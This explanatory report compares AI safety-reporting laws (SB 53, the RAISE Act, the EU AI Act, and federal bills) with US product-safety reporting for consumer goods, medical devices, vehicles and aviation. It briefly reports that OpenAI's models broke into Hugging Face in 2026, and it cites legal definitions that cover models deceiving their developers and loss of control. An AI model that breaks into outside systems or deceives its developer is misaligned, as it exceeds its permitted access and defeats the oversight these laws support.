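# Government standards for AI safety reporting, compared with product-safety reporting

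## What a safety reporting duty is and which ones apply to AI

A safety reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about specified events, risks or facts. In the United States, aircraft operators report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, carmakers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and doctors report bad reactions to vaccines to a database that two federal health agencies run. In the mid-2020s, governments began to impose similar duties on developers of advanced AI models. The European Union did so in its 2024 AI Act, and California in a 2025 law. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's, and members of Congress have proposed federal versions.

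*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists four choices that a reporting system has to settle: which events people must report, what information they must give, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. A legal duty also needs a deadline, rules on how authorities and courts may use a report, and a penalty for failing to report. The event or knowledge that creates the duty is called its trigger, and a badly defined trigger can make the other parts useless. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, California officials said that the state's reporting law did not cover the breach.

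### Terms the AI laws use

The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable AI models of its day. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so California's Senate Bill 53, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build the model from data. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later training the developer adds to an existing model. The model must also be general-purpose, which excludes a weather-forecasting system regardless of its training compute. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

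Training produces the model weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these as numerical parameters that determine, step by step, how a network turns an input into an output. For practical purposes, the weights are the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so lawmakers included theft of weights among the reportable events.

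SB 53 defines deployment as giving outsiders access to a frontier model so that they can use it, change it, copy it or build it into their own software. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not count. Internal use is a developer's use of its own model within the company, for instance to write code or run experiments, and it often starts before public release. SB 53 attaches duties to internal use but does not define it. Bommasani and colleagues cite biosecurity as a precedent for overseeing internal use, since biosecurity rules govern research inside a laboratory even if nothing ever leaves it.

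### One duty taken apart

SB 53, the American law already in force, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Roughly, these incidents are death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

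The developer sends the report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which the agency describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's public records law, but Cal OES and the attorney general may share it with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

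The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and didn't report an incident would break the law but face no penalty under that clause.

### Incidents, dangers and schedules

SB 53's 15-day report is an incident report, which the developer must send to the state after something has happened. Accident reports in aviation work the same way. These reports are useful because they concern facts, but they come only after the incident.

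A second type of report concerns a danger that has not yet caused harm. The clearest AI example is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require developers of designated models to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model has certain capabilities, including materially helping people to build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure. The bill also covers near misses, which are events that could have caused reportable harm but did not. A near miss must be reported if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented it. One case the bill mentions is a user who lacked the intent or ability to do damage.

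Scheduled reports are due at a fixed time or when a model is released, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. One advantage of scheduled reports is that officials can notice when one is missing and ask about it. If a company files no incident report in a given quarter, the state cannot tell whether there was no incident or the company concealed one.

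The name of a reporting duty is a poor guide to its type. A duty to report "incidents" can also be a duty to report dangers, depending on how the law defines its trigger. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if death or bodily injury results. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same term without that condition, so a theft that killed or injured no one would be reportable. SB 53 also includes one event that doesn't require harm, which is deceptive behavior by a model.

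### The case for making reports mandatory

California's SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should proceed. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill, but the legislature cited it in SB 53's opening findings. Its chapter on what it calls adverse event reporting contains most of the material for an argument in favour of mandatory reporting. The argument is that developers know things about their models that governments do not, that they have reasons to keep some of this to themselves, and that governments can do something useful with what they learn, though each of these claims is open to doubt.

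The gap in knowledge is the easiest to support. Developers train the models, run the safety tests and see much of the usage. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they tell the public. On average, they scored 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use. Those figures are two years old, and SB 53 has since forced developers to publish some information, so they probably overstate today's gap in public knowledge of safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on how to put SB 53 into practice, still assumes that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

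Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone cannot adequately understand the technology's risks and harms, and observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm. A company that releases its weights for anyone to download may know little about what people do with them. SB 53's 15 days run from discovery, so a company that does not look for incidents may never have one to report. Bommasani and colleagues propose combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 does this in part, since Cal OES must accept incident reports from the public but has to review only those from developers.

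A company may stay silent because a report could lead to lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny or bad press, or help a competitor. Bommasani and colleagues describe tobacco and oil companies that kept damaging research from the public, but stress that they do not ascribe the same motives to AI firms. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

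A legal requirement to report doesn't remove these motives. Bommasani and colleagues concede that compliance is low in some mandatory systems, such as those for vaccine reactions, and a nervous company can interpret the reporting trigger narrowly enough to decide that it has nothing to report. They expect reporting to work best where companies and regulators both want to fix the problem, or where the law makes honesty safer. Their example of the second is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the federal aviation regulator and which takes reports in confidence. The AI Incident Reporting Act adopts the idea through a use restriction, which limits how authorities or courts may use a report against whoever filed it. These problems seem to be more an objection to careless drafting than to mandates as such, since under a voluntary system the same companies would have the same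 motives and face no penalty for failing to report.

The claim that governments can act on reports is the weakest of the three. An agency that sees reports from several companies can spot a flaw their models share and warn the others, or pass a case to a regulator that already has power over, say, medical devices. It can also learn of harms that lawmakers didn't anticipate. But it needs staff who can read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, will need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory reports of cyber incidents, although they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. They also warn that broad reporting criteria have overwhelmed agencies elsewhere with trivial reports.

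To address the last problem, they propose starting with a narrowly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in. California followed only the first half of this advice. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, but the yearly review it requires from the state's Department of Technology covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer instead. Nobody has an ongoing duty to check whether the list of incidents is still the right one.

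A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed. On this view, a report has value because it informs the next law, even if the agency that receives it can do nothing about the event. This assumes that legislators will have time to write that law.

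### Laws and bills in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

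In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

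Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in mid-2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws, which the draft would partly displace for three years. In July they put one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That bill was still in committee in September, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

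The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Any bills the present one has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start over in committee. Nobody had introduced the Great American AI Act by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), so there is no bill to lapse. The same article describes two bills that California legislators introduced on December 7. AB 1 would add independent evaluators and emergency powers to the state's rules, and SB 27 would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power. The change of Congress does not affect either bill, since both belong to California's new session.

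| Name | Place | Status in December 2026 | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | In force | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose AI duties | European Union | In force | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI duties | European Union | Enacted; postponed in July 2026 | December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 |
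| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Introduced July 23, 2026; referred to House committees | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | United States | Introduced June 25, 2026; referred to House committee | None |
| Great American AI Act | United States | Discussion draft; not introduced | None |

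## How product-safety law makes manufacturers report

American manufacturers had to report dangerous products to the federal government long before anyone proposed the same for AI. The reporting rules for consumer products and for vehicles both date from 1978, though agencies have amended them many times since. Like AI laws, these rules and similar ones for medical devices have to deal with companies that learn their products may be dangerous and have reasons to wait before telling anyone.

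### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers of household goods to report safety problems to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent federal agency. They must report once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety standard, has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, a guide for companies, confirms that the duty applies even if the product has not hurt anyone. SB 53's incident reports, by contrast, mostly concern harm that has already happened.

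The statute requires companies to report "immediately", which Part 1115 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the official collection of federal agencies' rules, defines as within 24 hours, excluding weekends and holidays. A company that is unsure whether it has anything to report may investigate for up to ten working days, or longer if it can justify the delay. After that, the CPSC presumes the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found. It also treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. SB 53's deadline runs only from discovery, a gap that a similar rule would close.

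The first report can be a phone call that identifies the product, its maker, the possible defect and the risk. The full report that follows contains a chronology beginning with the first relevant piece of information, copies or summaries of complaints, the number of units and who holds them, any design changes, and the company's plans for warnings, repairs or refunds. The chief executive signs it unless he or she has delegated this in writing. A company may deny in its report that the product is dangerous. This rule is sensible because a company that had to admit a defect would wait to report until it was certain.

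Reports are confidential by default. The CPSC can disclose one only if the company consents, or after the agency has filed a legal complaint about the product, reached a settlement on a remedy, or published a health or safety finding.

A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty, and it is treated as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would have known. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* sets the maximum at $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) raised these to $120,000 and $17.15 million to account for inflation, and the next adjustment was due by December 1, 2026. Willful violations are crimes, and the individuals responsible can be sentenced to up to five years in prison.

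### Medical devices

*Medical Device Reporting* (2017), Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to report to the agency when it has information, from any source, that reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. User error counts as a cause, so the manufacturer must report even if, for example, a nurse pressed the wrong button.

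Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a repeat of the same fault, in that device or a similar one, would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury. If an infusion pump stops while a nurse is watching, the patient may be unharmed, but the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if the same fault would be likely to seriously injure a patient on another day.

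The usual deadline is 30 calendar days after any employee becomes aware of the event. It shortens to five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for such reports in writing. Within ten working days, hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

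The Code of Federal Regulations section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the manufacturer to investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The manufacturer must also try to obtain any information missing from a hospital's report, explain any remaining gaps, and file a supplement if it learns more. The FDA publishes reports in a database called MAUDE after removing trade secrets and personal details.

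Failing to report is a prohibited act under federal law. The statute allows civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation adjustments. These penalties apply to a reporting failure only if it was significant or knowing, or put public health at risk.

### Vehicles

Carmakers have several reporting duties to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The oldest is the defect notice. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA within five working days after it determines that a defect is related to safety, or that a vehicle breaks a federal standard. In the notice, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles, estimate the percentage that have the defect, list the warranty claims and field reports that led to the decision, and describe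 the repair program. NHTSA publishes recall information.

The weakness of this rule is that the five days start when the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a safety defect exists, so a manufacturer that postpones the decision also postpones the deadline. Congress added a second duty in 2000, after Firestone tires failed on Ford Explorers. According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, companies that build 5,000 or more light vehicles a year must send quarterly data on claims of death, injury and property damage, and on consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports. The data arrive about two months after each quarter ends. Smaller manufacturers report only claims involving deaths.

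Manufacturers file early-warning reports without having to judge whether anything is wrong with a car, so NHTSA can notice a rise in warranty claims for one model before the manufacturer concedes a defect. The public sees less of this data than NHTSA does. NHTSA's *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more* lists warranty claims, field reports and consumer complaints among the data that the agency automatically keeps confidential.

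The third duty concerns crashes that involve driving software. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. NHTSA issued the current version, the order's third amendment, on April 24, 2025, effective June 16. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company named in the order must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash had a listed outcome, such as a death, a trip to the hospital or a deployed airbag. The duty applies whether or not the software was at fault. The deadline for reporting these crashes is now five days, up from one in the original order.

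In 2015, Congress set the maximum civil penalty for a related series of vehicle safety violations at $105 million. Inflation adjustments have since raised it to nearly $140 million, about eight times the limit for consumer products. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a person who corrects a misleading report or submits a missing one within 30 days can avoid criminal penalties, as long as they did not know the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury.

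| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Information reasonably supporting a defect, breach of a standard or unreasonable risk | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | CPSC | Confidential, with exceptions |
| Medical devices | Possible link to death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | FDA | Yes, with deletions |
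| Vehicle defect notices | Decision that a defect is safety-related | 5 working days | NHTSA | Yes |
| Early-warning data | End of each quarter | About 60 days | NHTSA | Partly |
| Automated-driving crashes | System on within 30 seconds of a crash with a listed outcome | 5 days for serious crashes | NHTSA | Partly |

The EU's general rule for consumer products is looser about timing. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, a manufacturer must notify national authorities "without undue delay" when a product causes an accident that kills someone or seriously harms their health. It must also notify them immediately if it has reason to believe that a product is dangerous, even without an accident. Both notices go through one online portal. The regulation lists a product's learning and predictive functions among the things that affect its safety,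 which would include the AI in a toy. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a model offered on its own as an online service.

### From report to recall

After receiving a report on a consumer product, CPSC staff investigate and make a preliminary decision on whether the product presents a substantial hazard. In many cases they find that it doesn't and take no action. Otherwise, the company usually proposes a corrective action plan, which explains how it will warn the public and whether it will repair the product, replace it or refund the price. The plan is not legally binding, and the company can state in it that it admits nothing. If the company refuses to act, the Commission can hold a hearing and order it to act, or ask a federal court to stop sales in the meantime.

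A recall can follow quickly once a company reports a hazard. According to a CPSC settlement notice (2026), Clorox did not report bacterial contamination in some of its cleaning products until September 2022. The recall followed on October 25. A slow recall may therefore be due less to the agency than to the company's delay in reporting.

With vehicles, the defect notice is effectively the first step of the recall. The manufacturer has already decided that the defect is real, and its notice must include the repair plan and the dates it expects to write to owners. A single medical device report, by contrast, is unlikely to cause a recall. The FDA receives more than 100,000 a month and looks for patterns among them.

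### Whether manufacturers comply

The best evidence comes from medical devices. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The study compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. About 71% arrived within 30 days. Another 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

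BMJ Group's press release for the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, opens by stating that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That total must include 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, about 600,000, or 16%, were late. Just three manufacturers submitted more than half of the late reports, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical company performs. Reports on high-risk devices were late more often (22.4%) than those on low-risk devices (6.9%).

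These figures probably understate the problem, because they exclude events that nobody reported and because a manufacturer could hide a delay by entering a later date for when it learned of the event. The researchers also could not determine why reports were late.

Outsiders cannot do the same count for consumer products because the reports are confidential. The evidence comes from penalty cases, which show how companies fail to report but not how often. CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgment, etc* (2026) describes one of the clearest, which concerns bicycle cranks made by the Japanese company Shimano. CPSC staff alleged that between 2013 and 2022 Shimano received thousands of warranty claims about cranks that could separate, along with dozens of injury reports from around the world. In the same period it made nine rounds of manufacturing and design changes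 to reduce the problem but did not report it immediately, which the law requires. By the time of the recall in September 2023, it knew of at least 4,519 separations. Shimano agreed to pay $11.5 million, about $17 for each crankset distributed in the United States, without admitting the charges.

In August 2026 the treadmill maker Johnson Health Tech agreed to pay a $16.875 million civil penalty, close to the legal maximum, after allegedly failing to report hundreds of incidents on time. It had already paid two penalties for similar failures, according to *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (Feldman, 2026). The new settlement requires the company to have a permanent product-safety officer, run yearly internal audits and submit sworn compliance reports for three years.

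The worst recent case involved Royal Sovereign, an importer of portable air conditioners that the CPSC links to more than 40 fires and one death. According to *When Silence Speaks*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, at least 12 of the fires happened after the company made a false submission to the agency. Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty to a crime. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026), its penalties and restitution came to more than $24 million, and the business closed. BJ's Wholesale Club, which sold the air conditioners, had separately agreed to pay $9 million for its own failure to report.

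A penalty that ruins a small importer may be trivial to a large company. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls the capped penalty "the cost of doing business" for such firms, and quotes Feldman, who raised a similar worry in 2021 about large online retailers. A Senate bill would remove the cap on penalties for a series of violations and raise the limit for each violation to $250,000, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act of 2026* (2026). The largest AI developers are worth far more than most treadmill makers, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

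Larger penalties might also make the reports worse. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and found that few combine learning from accidents with punishing those responsible, because fear of punishment makes people less candid. The consumer-product regime partly avoids this conflict, since the penalties above are for late or false reports, not for making a defective product. But a prompt report can lead to an expensive recall and lawsuits. A company deciding whether to file must weigh those costs against the chance that the agency will find out about the defect anyway.

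### The Cruise robotaxi crash

A company can also file a report on time but leave out the important part. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

At the time, NHTSA's Standing General Order required Cruise to report the crash within one day and send an update after ten. Cruise filed both reports, but neither mentioned that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept more reporting duties. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The California Public Utilities Commission collected another $112,500.

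These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise suffered more when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The department acted partly because it believed Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 of them to update their software.

The order's trigger worked, in that Cruise knew it had to report the crash and did so without any argument over whether its software was to blame. But Cruise left out that the car's software had made it move again after the first impact. That mattered most for judging the software, because a human driver had caused the first impact. Regulators could learn of the omitted movement from other evidence, including the car's video, but if an AI model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the developer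 may hold the only record.

### Is a model a product?

Product-safety law is written for objects that somebody sells or hands over. The Consumer Product Safety Act applies to goods "distributed in commerce", the device rules to devices that a company markets, and the vehicle defect rules to vehicles that have left the manufacturer's direct control. Most leading AI models are hosted, meaning they stay on servers the developer owns or rents while customers send requests over the internet. A model in internal use may have no customers. On a literal reading, only a model whose weights the developer has released for download resembles a vehicle that has left the manufacturer's direct control.

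Courts have started to consider whether AI software is a product in lawsuits over harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. The judge treated the company's app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive avoids the question by including software in its definition of a product.

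Whether an AI system legally counts as a product matters less for reporting than for who can sue and which agency can order a recall. A legislature can attach the reporting duty directly to a type of model or company, as California did in SB 53, and include internal use without calling anything a product. NHTSA's Standing General Order similarly covers companies that operate automated vehicles as well as those that make them. Cruise had to report even though it ran its robotaxis itself and had not sold them to the public.

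### Defects without a specification

Engineers can test a brake against its specification, but no comparable document defines how a general-purpose model should respond to every request. If nobody can say what correct behavior is, it is hard to see how a company could have a duty to report departures from it.

The medical device rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended", and specifications include every claim on the label. A developer's published statements about its AI model could be treated like label claims, and SB 53 already requires frontier developers to publish some. If a company said that its model would refuse to help with biological weapons and the model helped, that would count as a malfunction. However, a developer could then have fewer failures counted as malfunctions by promising less.

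The CPSC defines a defect as any "fault, flaw, or irregularity" that causes weakness, failure or inadequacy, regardless of what the maker promised. A product can be defective even if the factory built it exactly as designed. One example in Part 1115 is a garage fan that is advertised to switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level but does not. The fan is defective even if nobody knows why it fails. A definition that does not require a known cause is useful for AI, since developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did.

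Two other examples involve features that are both useful and dangerous. A knife's sharpness is not a defect, because the knife would be useless without it. A kite made of electrically conductive material is defective, even though the material makes it more attractive, because it can electrocute someone if it touches a power line. To tell such cases apart, the CPSC weighs a product's usefulness against the severity of the risk, the number of people exposed, how obvious the danger is, and how foreseeable misuse is.

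A model's skill at finding security flaws looks more like the knife's edge, since people who defend computer systems need the same skill as those who attack them. But anyone can see that a knife is sharp, while users, and sometimes developers, may not know how capable a model is until someone tests it. The CPSC's method can account for this difference, although it gives a company plenty of room to decide in its own favor. For consumer products, the agency responds to that problem by urging companies to report if in doubt and assuring them that they admit nothing by reporting.

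Model failures are harder to report because they are unpredictable. A carmaker can estimate what percentage of its vehicles have a cracked part, but every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaw. That flaw may appear in only one conversation in a million, and engineers may not be able to reproduce it. A report would need to include how often the failure occurs and under what conditions. The rule would also need a severity test like the one for medical devices. Without it, the agency would have to read about every bad answer from a popular chatbot and would soon have more reports than the FDA does.

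### Tracing a harm to a model

Someone injured by a collapsing ladder has the ladder as evidence, but when a chatbot contributes to a poisoning or a fraud, the evidence may be spread across several organizations. The developer of a hosted model may have logs of the conversation without knowing what happened next. The victim knows about the harm but not which model was involved, and another company may have built the app that connected the victim to the model. If the model's weights are public, the developer may have no logs at all.

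Product-safety law requires manufacturers to report before causation is proven. A device manufacturer must report if its product "may have" contributed to a death, and must also investigate. An AI law could use the same wording, but it would require a great many reports if it applied to every crime whose perpetrator had used a chatbot. The Standing General Order requires reports of crashes in which the system was switched on, whether or not it caused them. This test works for robotaxis, because their location at the time of a crash is known, but it would work less well for a model that helped someone plan an attack months earlier.

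Another response is to require reports from more than one company. If a faulty part is in new vehicles from several manufacturers, the vehicle rules require the parts maker to report on the part and each carmaker to report on its own vehicles. The parts maker must also name the companies that bought the part for use in new vehicles. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would report a flaw in the model and name its business customers, while a company that had built a medical assistant on the model would report what happened to patients. The American state laws put the duty only on developers, which is simpler but leaves out the companies closest to the harm.

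Wei and Heim make a similar case for wider coverage. They use the example of farm pesticides, where poison control centers, doctors, farm workers and several federal agencies all contribute information because the damage can appear far from the person who sprayed them. Someone still has to combine this information. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents, modeled on those that investigate transport accidents.

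### What a recall would mean

Recalling a hosted model could be easier than recalling any physical product. The developer controls the only copies and can withdraw the model, return to an earlier version or block a category of requests, and the change reaches every user at once. Cruise's recall shows that regulators already accept a software update as a remedy. But a recall can disrupt customers who have built services around the withdrawn version, and a replacement may have faults of its own. An agency would therefore need to be able to accept partial measures, such as restricting a dangerous function to vetted users, much as the CPSC accepts repairs instead of refunds.

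Shimano's cranks illustrate a problem with easy repairs. A developer can fix a dangerous fault overnight without telling anyone, so the government never learns of it and competitors whose models may share it get no warning. Part 1115 lists safety-related design changes among the things a company should examine when deciding whether to report. An AI law could similarly treat a safety patch as evidence that the developer knew of a danger. The rule would need some limit, since developers adjust their models constantly and most changes are minor.

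A developer cannot fully recall a model whose weights it has released, because anyone may have copied them and the developer has no equivalent of the purchaser lists that carmakers must keep. It can stop distributing the model, ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove it, and offer a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. It can also warn users about the problem so that they can add safeguards. However, people with bad intentions can also learn from the warning which version to keep, a drawback that a treadmill recall does not have. If a developer intends to release a model's weights, a report is therefore much more useful before the release than afterwards.

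## How aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity report incidents

Governments collect incident reports in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity largely for emergency response and learning, whereas reports about faulty products are useful mainly because they can lead to a repair or recall. An agency that hears of a reactor fault or a computer break-in within hours may be able to limit the damage. Reports also help agencies learn why something went wrong so that other operators can avoid it. Both purposes differ from accountability, which means making someone answer for harm through penalties or lawsuits.

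The purpose of a reporting regime affects most of its other features. Officials handling an emergency need a report quickly, even if it has gaps, while investigators looking for the cause can wait weeks for a candid and detailed account. Prosecutors, unlike these two groups, need to establish who was at fault.

### Accident notices in aviation

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. An accident is an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. The rule defines these terms closely. For example, a broken leg counts as a serious injury, but a simple fracture of a toe does not.

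The operator must also give immediate notice of certain serious incidents, even if nobody is hurt. These include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, and an airliner landing on a taxiway. Most entries on the list require little judgment, so an operator can rarely argue that an event was not dangerous enough to report.

The first notice gives the aircraft's identity, its position, the number of people killed or seriously injured, and the nature of the accident as far as the operator knows it. The operator then files a written report within ten days of an accident, but files one for a serious incident only if the NTSB asks.

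In the meantime, the operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and any internal documents about the event. It may move wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to keep its logs, the exact version of the model, and the software that connected the model to other systems. Otherwise, a developer could accidentally destroy evidence by installing an update.

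The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot regulate airlines. Wei and Heim think this independence makes its investigations more cooperative. The NTSB also lets outside experts and companies take part, and companies have a reason to join because they gain access to information about the accident.

### How NASA's reporting system protects pilots

Many mistakes in aviation never become accidents or listed incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, learns about them partly through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA created the system after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information. Reporting is voluntary and open to pilots, air traffic controllers, flight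 attendants, mechanics and ground staff. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people have less reason to fear telling it about their own mistakes.

The reporter fills in a form, on paper or online, that has a separate strip for their name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it does, NASA forwards it to the responsible agencies with the name attached. Otherwise, analysts read the report and can call the reporter with questions before NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing. NASA then removes the names of people and companies, along with other identifying details, and adds the report to a database.

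Federal rules bar the FAA from using an ASRS report to discipline anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. But the FAA still acts on violations it learns about from other sources, such as an air traffic controller. A pilot in that position can show the stamped strip to prove that he or she filed a report. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the case meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. According to NASA (2021), the pilot must also have had no finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

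The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report quickly, but it also lets some rule-breakers off. This drawback seems small, since the conditions exclude deliberate violations and the FAA would never have heard of many of the others.

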